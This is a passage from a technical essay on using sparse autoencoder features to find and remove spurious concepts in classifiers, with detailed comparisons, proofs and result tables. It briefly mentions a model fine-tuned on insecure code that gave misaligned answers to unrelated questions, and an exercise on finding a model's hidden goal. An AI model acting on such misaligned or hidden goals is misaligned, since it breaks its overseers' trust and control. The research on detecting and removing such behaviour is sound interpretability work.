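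The DeepMind team used SAE features to find problems in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the near-perfect linear probe had benefited from the SAE. Smith and colleagues say they might never have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, though they think that reading a linear probe's top tokens, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, would probably have worked too.

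After these and other disappointing results, the team made research on improving SAEs a lower priority, but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring data and unexplained behaviour. Their experience suggests that a person can read features to find a spurious concept, then remove it in whatever way works best. SHIFT doesn't separate these two steps. For the biographies, a person could notice gender on the shortlist and delete the gendered words.

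### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues generalize this pattern. They argue that SAEs have done badly on tasks that start with a known concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs or making a model flatter less, where other methods can target the concept directly. SAEs have done well when the task is to find concepts nobody could name beforehand, such as what makes people click on headlines or what a model represents while it plans a rhyme.

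Rebuilding an activation from the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) loses information, so a probe on the features has less information to use than a probe on the activation itself. Prompting is hard to beat for changing a model's output because developers train models to follow instructions. But neither a probe nor a prompt produces a list of concepts to consider. An SAE narrows an endless range of possible concepts to a few thousand, from which researchers can easily select the ones that predict a given outcome. Errors also matter less in discovery. A feature that misses half the headlines about surprise is a poor detector, but researchers can still use it to form a hypothesis about surprise, then check that hypothesis by labelling the headlines directly.

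The dataset faults count against this argument. Peng and colleagues correctly treat the 113 probing tasks as evidence about known concepts, but finding the full stops was a discovery, and an ordinary probe could also have made it. This doesn't rule out their view, since the ordinary probe only confirmed what a feature had already suggested. Their better evidence is HypotheSAEs, which beat pipelines based on topic models, short word sequences and prompting a language model. However, that comparison tested how well methods find patterns in labelled texts, while SHIFT has to find what a classifier uses.

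SHIFT combines both kinds of task, since the shortlist is meant to discover concepts and ablation then acts on a concept that someone has recognised. The published accuracies mainly measure ablation, because the judges already knew that gender was the problem. Peng and colleagues' argument implies that a simpler method should do as well at acting on a known concept, and word deletion did as well as ablation here.

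But researchers may know a concept's name and still lack data that isolate it. Most methods that beat SAEs on known concepts learn from labelled examples, and on the ambiguous set such a method would learn gender and profession together. Marks emphasises the advantage of SAEs in this situation. The table sorts the methods by whether the concept is known and whether there are data that isolate it.

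| | Some examples separate the concepts | No examples separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious concept known | Group DRO, LEACE | Word deletion, concept bottleneck, ablating features |
| Spurious concept unknown | Just Train Twice | Reading a shortlist, reading the head's top tokens, asking a language model |

The SHIFT experiment belongs in the upper right cell, where SHIFT matched word deletion and beat the concept bottleneck. The claim that SHIFT works when the unintended signal is unknown belongs in the lower right cell, where neither SHIFT nor the competing methods have results on the biographies. The newsgroup experiment of Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, in which crowd workers disabled features for posters' names, comes closer to fitting that cell, but it did not compare this approach with another method of discovery.

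### A fair test of discovery

The obvious alternative is to give a language model biographies from both classes and ask how they differ. On the ambiguous set, it would almost certainly mention that all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. Simple word statistics would also work. *RAZOR* (2024), for example, looks for shortcut words by comparing their weighted frequencies across classes, and would easily find "he" and "she". The biographies are therefore too easy for testing discovery, as they are for testing removal. Marks recalls that searching the training data by meaning was also a good alternative to SAEs in an exercise where researchers looked for a model's hidden goal.

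These methods share a weakness because they examine only the data. Marks and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues each trained a Gemma-2-2B head on the same two groups of biographies, but the first head relied more on gender and the second more on profession. A language model that compared the two classes would give the same answer for both heads. Attribution scores depend on the head's weights, so a shortlist based on them could at least show how much more the first head relies on gender.

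Researchers can make up for this weakness by testing the language model's suggestions on the classifier, as Ravuru and Srivastava did with their edited sentences. For the biographies, swapping "she" and "he" would show within minutes how much each head depends on pronouns. Combining a language model with such tests needs no SAE and is probably the strongest alternative to SHIFT. It should work best for cues that are easy to edit, and less well for cues such as overall style, where an edit may change other things too.

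There is also a rival that examines only the weights. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the direction in which fine-tuning changes a language model most. Their idea is that a spurious trait shared by every training example, such as a malicious tone, pushes the weights the same way each time, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. If $u_S$ and $v_S$ are the trait's true output and input directions, and $u_1$ and $v_1$ the strongest ones in the weight change, they prove that

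$$|u_1\cdot u_S|\times|v_1\cdot v_S| \ge 1-\frac{2m}{a\sqrt{r}}-\varepsilon_N.$$

Here $a$ is the average strength of the trait's push, $m$ is the strength of the task's average push, and $r$ is the number of directions over which the task spreads. The last term, $\varepsilon_N$, is larger when examples vary more and shrinks as the number of examples $N$ grows. If $a$ is five times $m$ and the task covers 16 directions, the middle term is $2/(5\times 4)=0.1$, so with enough data the match is at least 0.9 out of 1.

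Gilligan-Lee and colleagues then fine-tune again while blocking changes along that direction. In a model trained on insecure code, this removed all the misaligned answers to unrelated questions and kept 98 percent of the task performance. But the method can't help with a classifier like the one for biographies. The weights of a two-class linear head form a single vector, so the strongest direction is the head itself, with gender and profession mixed together. Even after fine-tuning a whole model, someone would have to interpret the direction to be sure it didn't represent the intended task.

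A fair test would use many classifiers and several kinds of spurious concept, some carried by single words and some by style or subject. The people who built the classifiers would keep these concepts secret and tell separate teams only what each classifier was for. Each team would have the same time and money. One team could read features with a tool like SAEfarer, which *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes. SAEfarer ranks features by the classifier's predictions and errors on the texts that activate them, though the error rankings would be of little use on an ambiguous set, which has hardly any errors. A second team could question a language model and edit texts, and a third could read the head's top tokens.

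Some of the classifiers should ignore the spurious concept in their training data. If 20 of 40 classifiers use it, a team that always names the most obvious difference between the classes would find all 20 problems but also raise 20 false alarms, so the score has to count both. To keep discovery separate from removal, the organisers should apply the same removal method to whatever each team names, then measure the results on balanced sets that no team has seen.

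## Concepts the dictionary misses

A shortlist of features can only reveal concepts that the SAE represents, whereas asking a language model how nurses' biographies differ from professors' could turn up anything in the texts. The shortlist can miss a concept the classifier relies on if the concept has no feature, if its feature doesn't activate on some of the texts, or if it is spread over so many features that none reaches the cutoff.

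### What the reconstruction leaves out

Marks and colleagues used sixteen Pythia dictionaries for the biographies. The reconstruction error, which contains no features to interpret, accounted for between 1 percent of the variance (in the MLP output of layer 2) and 17 percent (in the attention output of layer 4). It accounted for 12 percent at the layer that the classifier head takes as input.

That percentage is a poor guide to what is missing. An activation in Pythia-70M has 512 coordinates, so 12 percent of the variance equals that of about 61 average directions, and a concept may need only one. But the head's input is an average over all the tokens of a biography. If the error varies randomly from token to token, averaging over 80 tokens makes it about nine times smaller. Averaging preserves any shift, however small, that a concept adds to the error in the same direction on every token,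 and the head can learn to use it.

SHIFT leaves the error in place, so anything in it still reaches the head after ablation. An SAE could learn some of what was in the biography classifier's error. *Decoding Dark Matter* trained the same dictionaries further on texts that resemble the biographies. The number of active features rose from 602 to 908, and the new ones explained some of the effect that the attribution analysis had assigned to the error terms.

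### Rare concepts

An SAE improves its reconstruction most by learning concepts that appear often. *Decoding Dark Matter* describes a 2024 example in which Anthropic researchers trained very large SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops or street intersections. They suggested that an SAE might need a billion features to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

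In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some of them thousands of times as frequent as others. They gave each SAE the right dictionary size and L0. All four architectures explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. Rarity was not the only obstacle, since BatchTopK recovered just 3 of the 3,200 directions when all were equally frequent, while TopK recovered 99.9 percent.

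SHIFT has trouble with concepts that are rare in the SAE's training text but common in the classifier's. Suppose all the reports on sick patients came from one hospital and end with its standard footer. The footer would appear in half of the classifier's training texts and perhaps nowhere in a general corpus. An SAE would have to rebuild it from features for its separate words, such as "radiology" and "department", which a judge would probably consider relevant to a medical task. The biographies don't test this case, because "he" and "she" are among the most common words in any general corpus.

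Specialised SAEs are one remedy. For the biographies, *Decoding Dark Matter* used five as examples to search a general corpus for similar texts, then trained the existing dictionaries further on the 8 million tokens it found. It also simulated a dictionary with gaps by keeping only the first 4,096 of 32,768 features. The table gives accuracies in percent on the balanced set.

| Dictionaries | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Worst group after retraining |
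|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialised | 90.2 | 53.4 | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| General, cut to an eighth | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 | 57.1 |
| Cut to an eighth, then specialised | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 | 88.5 |

With the full dictionaries, specialising raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points before retraining but by only half a point afterwards. The 12.5-point gain may partly reflect how the researchers chose features. They used gender labels from the balanced set and tuned the number of features to ablate, whereas the figures for the general dictionaries are identical to those of Marks and colleagues, who had people choose the features.

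The cut dictionaries are more informative. Even when gender labels guided the choice of features to ablate, the classifier was still 36 points more accurate on male professors and female nurses than on female professors and male nurses. Retraining raised the difference to 38 points. Someone with only ambiguous data would not have noticed the problem, because the retrained classifier was still about 99 percent accurate on the two groups it had trained on. Specialising the cut dictionaries removed nearly all of the difference.

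The researchers also tried changing the training loss so that an SAE pays more attention to badly rebuilt texts. With $L_i$ as the usual loss on text $i$, their tilted loss is

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right).$$

The tilted loss is close to the ordinary average when $t$ is near zero, and close to the worst single loss when $t$ is very large. If 99 texts have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 3, the average is 1.02, but the tilted loss at $t = 5$ is 2.08, so improving the one bad text matters much more. On physics papers, tilted training captured more of the rare terms. The researchers did not use it on the biographies.

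The search can use the classifier's training texts as examples, without labels. But searching a general corpus won't find a footer that the corpus doesn't contain. Training the SAE directly on the classifier's texts would expose it to the footer, though it might merge concepts that always occur together in those texts.

### Split and absorbed features

A frequent concept can also lack a single feature that covers it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which a dictionary may split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, with no feature for punctuation in general. If the classifier relies on punctuation in general, each of these features gets only part of the attribution score, and all of them may fall below the cutoff. Adding up the scores of features with similar labels or directions before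 applying the cutoff would catch some of these cases.

Absorption is harder to notice. A general feature exists and appears correct, but it fails to activate on inputs that a narrower feature covers. For example, a feature for numbers may stop responding to dates once dates have their own feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a derivation by Chanin and colleagues that shows why training rewards absorption.

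In the biographies, let $g$ be the direction for being about a woman and $a$ the direction for the word "alumna", perpendicular and both of length one. The word always refers to a woman, so its activation is $g + a$. Two features with the directions $g$ and $a$ reconstruct it with a strength of 1 each, for a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature with the direction $(g+a)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs it equally well with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, which lowers the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore keeps the gender feature inactive on "alumna", reducing the penalty by $0.59\lambda$ each time the word appears, while the feature still handles every other token about women. In an SAE with a fixed number of active features, the combined feature instead frees one of them.

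A judge who sees a feature that responds to "alumna" might label it "university graduates" and so keep it as relevant to profession. Ablating the gender feature would have no effect on this word, and $g$ would still reach the head.

Researchers usually measure absorption with first letters, because they know the right answer for every word. They train a simple classifier to detect words that start with a given letter, such as S, and find the SAE features that best detect the same words. Then they look for words that the classifier detects but those features miss, and check whether another feature supplies the missing signal. The strict criterion in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) requires the main features to be practically zero and one other feature to supply at least 40 percent of the signal. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural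 Networks*, average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose as dictionaries became larger and sparser.

In a milder form, the general feature weakens as the narrow one gets stronger. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found both forms in SAEs trained on image data. The milder form would lower the general feature's attribution score, even though the feature would still activate.

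Features also stop activating for reasons that nobody has fully explained. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that adding an adjective to a prompt makes some active features drop out. Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed broadly the same pattern as the other SAEs, which suggests that absorption is not the main cause.

A large enough dictionary may restore the general feature. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs of many sizes on text embeddings and tracked the feature for words that start with "a". The table shows the share of words in each of four groups that activated this feature.

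| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the general "a" feature on most of those words, and each of their directions contained much of the general "a" direction. The largest dictionary had room for both the general feature and the narrow ones. It also allowed 128 active features per text, while the two smaller ones allowed 32. When the researchers raised that number for the smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. The measured rise in absorption with dictionary size may therefore be partly due to too low an L0, which is another reason to choose an SAE with a fairly high L0.

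### Concepts without a single direction

An SAE represents a concept as one direction whose strength goes up or down. Some concepts don't seem to have that form. The months of the year, for example, could lie on a circle, with December next to January. A classifier might use such a concept if the texts in one class came from web pages written in spring.

Suppose an SAE covers the circle with twelve evenly spaced directions and activates the nearest one. The reconstruction then misses only about 2 percent of the squared length on average, so it looks fine. But the concept is split among twelve features, such as "March" and "April", and all of them may fall below the cutoff.

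Such concepts can also crowd out rare ones. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats SAE training as the problem of dividing $N$ features among concepts so as to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $p_i$ is how often concept $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is how many features it gets, and $L_i$ is the loss that remains on it. Say a curved concept occurs on a tenth of all tokens, and one more feature would lower its loss by 0.001. That saves 0.0001 on average. A concept that occurs on one token in 100,000 and has no feature yet might save 1 each time, which averages only 0.00001. The extra feature goes to the concept that already has plenty. The model assumes that each feature serves a single concept and that concepts don't overlap, which its authors concede is not true in practice.

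Peng, Kleinberg and Garg doubt that curved concepts need special treatment. They found that small sets of ordinary features can reproduce curved arrangements of dates and colours, because neighbouring features tend to be active together. Even if they are right, a person reading a list of features would still have to notice that these belong together.

### What another training run would have found

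The features an SAE learns depend on its random initialization. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then matched features one-to-one between the two SAEs to maximize overall cosine similarity, once using the vectors that detect features and once using the vectors that rebuild activations. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same match both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

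By this standard, two dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words.

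The dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained were probably more stable than this, since Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the standard ReLU architecture than with TopK. The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching features was 2 percent after 5 million tokens and 29 percent after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the full run. SCR scores didn't improve consistently with more data. Karvonen and colleagues found that SCR scores approach their final level after 20 million tokens, but a person reading the features of an SAE stopped at that point would probably see a rather different list than after the full run.

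None of this measures how much a shortlist changes from run to run. Paulo and Belrose count all features equally, whereas a shortlist contains the few that affect the classifier most. Ghosh and colleagues also cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that features that change with the seed carry little predictive information and lie in small subspaces that recur across seeds. Different runs would then divide the same region of activation space in different ways. Removing every feature in the region would have much the same effect whichever run they came from, but a judge who recognised the concept in one set of features might not recognise it in another. Comparing the shortlists from three or four seeds would show how serious this is for a given classifier.

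It is also possible to use several SAEs at once. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, tried two ways of doing so. In bagging, SAEs from different seeds each rebuild the activation, and the ensemble averages the results. In boosting, each new SAE learns to rebuild what the earlier ones have left over:

$$r_1 = x, \qquad r_{j+1} = r_j - \hat{r}_j, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j \hat{r}_j,$$

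where $\hat{r}_j$ is the $j$th SAE's reconstruction of the remainder $r_j$. Boosting thus also gives readable features to part of the reconstruction error. On Gemma-2-2B, eight boosted SAEs explained 99.5 percent of the variance, against 94.8 percent for one SAE with as many features in total. The later SAEs tended to learn narrower concepts, and labels predicted the ensemble's features about as well as those of the single large SAE.

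In the SCR test with professors and nurses, boosting scored 0.066, the single large SAE 0.047 and bagging 0.021. Boosting also scored highest for three other pairs of professions, although the confidence intervals often overlap. All these scores are tiny on a scale where 1 is the maximum possible improvement, so they are weak evidence that ensembles help with spurious concepts.

Bagging is at a particular disadvantage in this test. Each of the eight SAEs supplies an eighth of the reconstruction, so removing a gender feature from one of them removes an eighth of what that feature represents. The test ablated 20 features, or two or three per SAE. A person using SHIFT could remove all the copies, though the shortlist would be several times as long.

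### Readable features where nothing was learned

A list of SAE features may also include some that reveal little about what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the labels for these SAEs' features scored about as well as labels for features from the trained models. A likely reason is that even a random network gives each token its own activation. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "she" in a network that has learned nothing about gender.

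Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random. In one version, the directions $v_i$ kept their random starting values. In another, training could move each direction only as long as its cosine similarity to its starting value stayed at or above 0.8, so at least 64 percent of its squared length was still random. A third version fixed the vectors that detect features at their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability (0.90 for fully trained SAEs) and 0.73 on a test of editing facts by changing features (0.72 for fully trained SAEs). They explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for fully trained SAEs.

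A dictionary full of readable features may not have found the directions the model uses, and the high ratings people gave features on the biography shortlist don't show that it did. Attribution scores and ablation are better evidence because they depend on $v_i$. Marks and colleagues tested ablation against random features from a trained dictionary, but the results of Korznikov and colleagues suggest the harder comparison of running all of SHIFT with a dictionary of random directions. If the classifier improved as much, the learned directions would not explain why SHIFT works.

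### Testing a list for gaps

Marks and colleagues tested their lists of features for subject-verb agreement in two ways that would also suit a classifier. Let $m(C)$ be the model's average performance when everything outside the list $C$ is set to its average value, $m(M)$ the performance of the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the performance with everything set to its average. The faithfulness of the list is

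$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A faithfulness of 1 means the list is enough to do the task. The second test, completeness, ablates only the list and calculates the same ratio, ideally 0, for everything that remains.

At the layer that the head reads, the two tests give the same information if $m$ is the difference between the head's average outputs for the two classes, because the head adds up contributions and the two ratios therefore sum to 1. In the invented example with five features, the faithfulness would be 2.781/4.0, or about 0.70.

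In earlier layers, the faithfulness and completeness tests can disagree. Suppose the model can recognise a woman from either a pronoun or a first name alone. A list with only the pronoun features could have a faithfulness near 1, but it would fail the completeness test because the model could still use first names and would do nearly as well with the listed features ablated. The opposite can happen when a task needs two features together. Ablating either one ruins performance, so a list with just one of them would pass the completeness test.

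On the agreement task, a list of about 100 features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia's performance, and a list of about 500 accounted for most of Gemma's. When neurons were used instead, it took around 50,000 to account for half of Gemma's performance. Ablating a few of the listed features was enough to destroy performance, even with all the error terms in place. But the lists that Marks and colleagues could annotate by hand, with 86 items for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, each had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

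Performance also depended heavily on the error terms. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream error terms, performance never fully recovered, however many features they included. A list can therefore pass the faithfulness test because it includes error terms, which nobody can interpret. Running the test twice, with the error terms kept and with them ablated, would show how much the result depends on them.

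Another difficulty is that Marks and colleagues left out the first third of each list. They did so because early features respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words from those that produced the list. Leaving out the same part for the biographies would remove the pronoun features immediately after the embeddings. Marks and colleagues report neither faithfulness nor completeness for the 67 features on the biography shortlist.

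A short list of features always omits many that have some influence. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports between 10,700 and 31,100 features per example with nonzero attribution scores. Most of these scores may be negligible, but only a completeness test can show whether their combined effect is large enough to matter.

### A head trained on the error

The reconstruction error is worth testing separately. One could compute the error $\epsilon(x)$ for each token, average it over each biography, and train a new head on these averages alone, using the ambiguous set. If the head does no better than chance on held-out biographies, a linear head can extract little information from the error at that layer, even after retraining.

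A high accuracy would be harder to interpret. A standard SAE underestimates every feature's strength, so some of the "she" signal stays in the error even when the dictionary has a good feature for "she". It would be sensible to project the directions of all the shortlisted features out of the error before training the head on it. If the head still does well, the error contains something that predicts the labels and isn't on the shortlist.

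That something could be profession, which would be harmless. The tester cannot determine this from the ambiguous set, but could take sentences from a general corpus, label them by their pronouns, and train a second head to predict gender from their reconstruction errors. This only works for a concept that somebody already suspects. To find an unsuspected concept, the tester could read the texts on which the first head's output is highest, or train another SAE on the error, as in boosting, and examine its features.

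A list that passes all these tests accounts for what the classifier does on texts like those in the tests, but it may fail on other texts. The head has some weight along nearly every direction, including those of concepts that no training biography contains. If the classifier later has to sort biographies written in Spanish, features that were inactive throughout the tests could affect its predictions. The tests also don't check the labels, so even a complete list can hide a spurious concept under an overly broad label.

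### Whether a complete list can exist

Paulo and Belrose doubt that there is one right way to divide activations into features, which anyone asking for a complete list must assume. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of activations, but that nobody should treat it as an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg defend the opposite view. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed set of $M$, and that the combinations are varied enough. They then prove that no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer directions per text. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many directions for some texts. If these assumptions are true, there is a definite set of "atomic" features, and a complete list of them would include every feature the classifier uses.

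They also prove which of these features an SAE should find. Let $p_i$ be how often feature $i$ is active and $T(m)$ the combined frequency of all features beyond the $m$ most common. A well-trained dictionary of size $m$ recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. If frequencies fall off with the square of a feature's rank, the guaranteed number of recovered features grows only with the square root of $m$, so doubling it takes a dictionary four times as large. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

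The theory predicts that features in a small dictionary should persist in larger ones, and about 70 percent of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features. This is consistent with the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found, since their dictionaries were much larger and small dictionaries hold mostly common features. But Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested only two models that turn whole texts into embeddings, and they counted two directions as a match if the angle between them was less than about 45 degrees. It is still unknown whether the theory fits the residual stream of a language model.

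The proof also requires that each feature sometimes occurs without each of the others, with an adjustment for narrow concepts that always imply a broader one. It therefore doesn't apply to an SAE trained only on the ambiguous biographies, where being a woman and being a nurse always occur together.

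## Larger models and other kinds of classifier

Running SHIFT on a new classifier takes computing time to train the dictionaries and score the features, and a person's time to read the shortlist. The time needed for these three tasks grows at different rates, and not all of it depends on the size of the language model.

### What each step costs

Training the SAEs takes the most computing. Dugan and colleagues trained twenty for their detectors of AI-written text, one for each of four layers in five settings. This took 185 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs, or about nine hours per SAE, although they started from the public Gemma Scope SAEs. Smaller jobs take less computing. In *SEM*, Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on the text embeddings of CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, in about 1.5 hours on one A100 GPU. Once trained, an SAE can be used for any number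 of classifiers built on the same model, as long as nobody fine-tunes the model in between.

Scoring takes minutes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* timed SHIFT on three models and compared it with a new method, CircuitLasso, which replaces interventions with sparse regression. CircuitLasso averages each feature's strength over the tokens of a biography, collects the averages for one layer in a matrix $Z$, and finds the weights $A$ that minimise

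$$\mathcal{L}(y, A^{\top} Z) + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1,$$

where $y$ contains the profession labels and $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss. This needs one forward pass per biography and no backward passes, which take about twice as much computation as forward ones. The time for the regression itself depends on the number of biographies and the size of the dictionary, however large the language model is.

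| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features selected, SHIFT | 49 | 65 | 71 |
| Features selected, CircuitLasso | 41 | 55 | 59 |
| Seconds, SHIFT | 258 | 371 | 908 |
| Seconds, CircuitLasso | 37 | 47 | 107 |
| Seconds with retraining, SHIFT | 356 | 477 | 1,056 |
| Seconds with retraining, CircuitLasso | 62 | 73 | 125 |

These times exclude reading. If a person needs two minutes per feature, reading the 71 features for Gemma-2-9B takes 142 minutes, while scoring them takes 15. CircuitLasso's faster scoring saves about 13 minutes, and its shorter list saves 24 minutes. Gemma-2-9B has about 130 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M, but SHIFT's list was only 45 percent longer. List length also depends on the settings, since Marks and colleagues' own shortlist was shorter for Gemma-2-2B than for Pythia-70M.

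CircuitLasso is faster partly because it trains a new sparse classifier on the features instead of inspecting an existing head. It ranks the features by the size of their weights in the new classifier, so the ranking describes that classifier. Finding out what a classifier already in use has learned would still require attribution scores. Ranking by weight alone would also put the invented punctuation feature, with its weight of 3.0, at the top of the list.

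CircuitLasso's speed may also make its results somewhat less complete. On a set of small transformers whose internal connections are known, it was about as accurate as attribution with integrated gradients and three times as fast. But 81 percent of its errors were missed connections, compared with 75 percent for the slower method. The paper treats false connections as worse than missed ones, but for SHIFT missed ones are worse, because a person can't reject a feature that isn't on the list.

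### The biographies on a nine-billion-parameter model

The table gives the accuracies for Gemma-2-9B on the balanced set, in percent.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 70.8 | 78.2 | 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 94.7 | 50.0 | 91.5 |
| Sparse probe on SAE features | 95.0 | 50.5 | 91.0 |
| SHIFT | 77.1 | 52.8 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 96.0 | 51.3 | 90.3 |
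| CircuitLasso | 81.5 | 50.3 | 69.8 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 96.9 | 50.5 | 91.5 |
| Oracle | 95.7 | 50.0 | 90.5 |

SHIFT still works on Gemma-2-9B, but so do nearly all the other methods. After retraining, its lead over the concept bottleneck in profession accuracy shrinks from 9.8 points on Pythia-70M to 4.1 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.3 on Gemma-2-9B, where the bottleneck is ahead on the worst group. The bottleneck's keyword vectors are probably better in a model that represents "nurse" and "tenure" more cleanly.

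I wouldn't rank the methods at the top of this table. Both retrained classifiers scored higher than the oracle, which learned from balanced labels and ought to be close to the best possible score, so differences of about a point are probably noise. Classifying the biographies has become too easy a task to show whether larger models need SAEs.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Dugan and colleagues' detectors are the most developed case other than the biographies. Schools, conferences and websites use such detectors to make decisions about people, and the researchers wanted one that would let an auditor read the reasons for its classifications.

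They took activations from four layers of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 features per layer, and recorded each feature's highest strength in each document. They then dropped every feature whose written label predicted its activity poorly, and trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the rest. They chose a penalty that left roughly 30 to 100 features active in a typical document, few enough for a person to list and read.

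This design avoids two of SHIFT's weaknesses. Its classifier uses only the strengths of reliably labeled features, so neither the reconstruction error nor the other features can affect its output. In this respect it resembles a concept bottleneck whose concepts come from an SAE. Classifiers built from decision trees, which can capture interactions between features, generally did about as well as the logistic regression. The features therefore act mostly independently and can reasonably be judged one at a time.

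The researchers compared three sources of features. The first was the public Gemma Scope SAEs, applied to the unmodified language model. For the second, they trained those SAEs further on the unmodified model's activations for texts from the detection task. For the third, they fine-tuned the whole language model as a detector, then trained the SAEs further on the detector's activations.

The main training set had 610,000 documents written by people and by 41 language models. The table gives the AUC on held-out documents of the same kind and on two collections of newer material. "Filtered" means that only features with a label score above 0.7 remained.

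| Detector | Familiar texts | New texts (COLING test) | New texts (RAID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylometric features, no SAE | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, no SAE | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Public SAEs | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Public SAEs, filtered | 0.952 | 0.882 | 0.930 |
| SAEs trained further | 0.978 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| SAEs trained further, filtered | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
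| SAEs on the fine-tuned detector | 0.995 | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| SAEs on the fine-tuned detector, filtered | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 |

The fine-tuned detector was nearly perfect on familiar texts but much worse on the COLING test set. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of the human authors in that set, it caught 53 percent of the AI-written texts. The filtered detector, which used the unmodified model and SAEs that had been trained further, caught 89 percent. Fine-tuning apparently taught the detector cues that fit its training data but did not carry over to the COLING texts.

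Only the SAEs on the fine-tuned detector help show what that detector learned. Their classifier came close to the detector's AUC on familiar texts and did badly on the same new texts as the detector, as a faithful copy should. The other two classifiers are new detectors that generalise better. They may be more useful to someone who only needs a good detector, but they don't address the question SHIFT is meant to answer.

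The fine-tuned detector also seems easier to decompose into SAE features. At layer 22, its SAE used about 7 active features per token and left 5 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 74 features and 14 percent for the SAE on the unmodified model. Fine-tuning for one narrow task may discard most of what the model represents at that layer. But 7 active features per token is few enough that the SAE may have merged correlated concepts.

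Filtering features by label quality lowered AUC on the COLING test set by 0.060 for the public SAEs, but by only 0.006 for the SAEs trained further. Apparently, many general-purpose features help detection but can't be described well. After further training on the task's own texts, much of that signal came instead from features with usable labels.

### Near-perfect detection of peer reviews

Dugan and colleagues also trained detectors on 106,413 human-written peer reviews from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR, paired with AI-written ones. Every detector they trained was almost perfect on held-out reviews, including the one that used only stylometric features such as punctuation and parts of speech. They took this as a sign of spurious cues and examined the most influential features of the fine-tuned detectors.

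| What the feature responds to | Human-written reviews | AI-written reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headings | 11 | 54,293 |
| An opening square bracket in a list | 7 | 22,541 |
| Numbered items such as "(1)" in the questions section | 21 | 27,425 |
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
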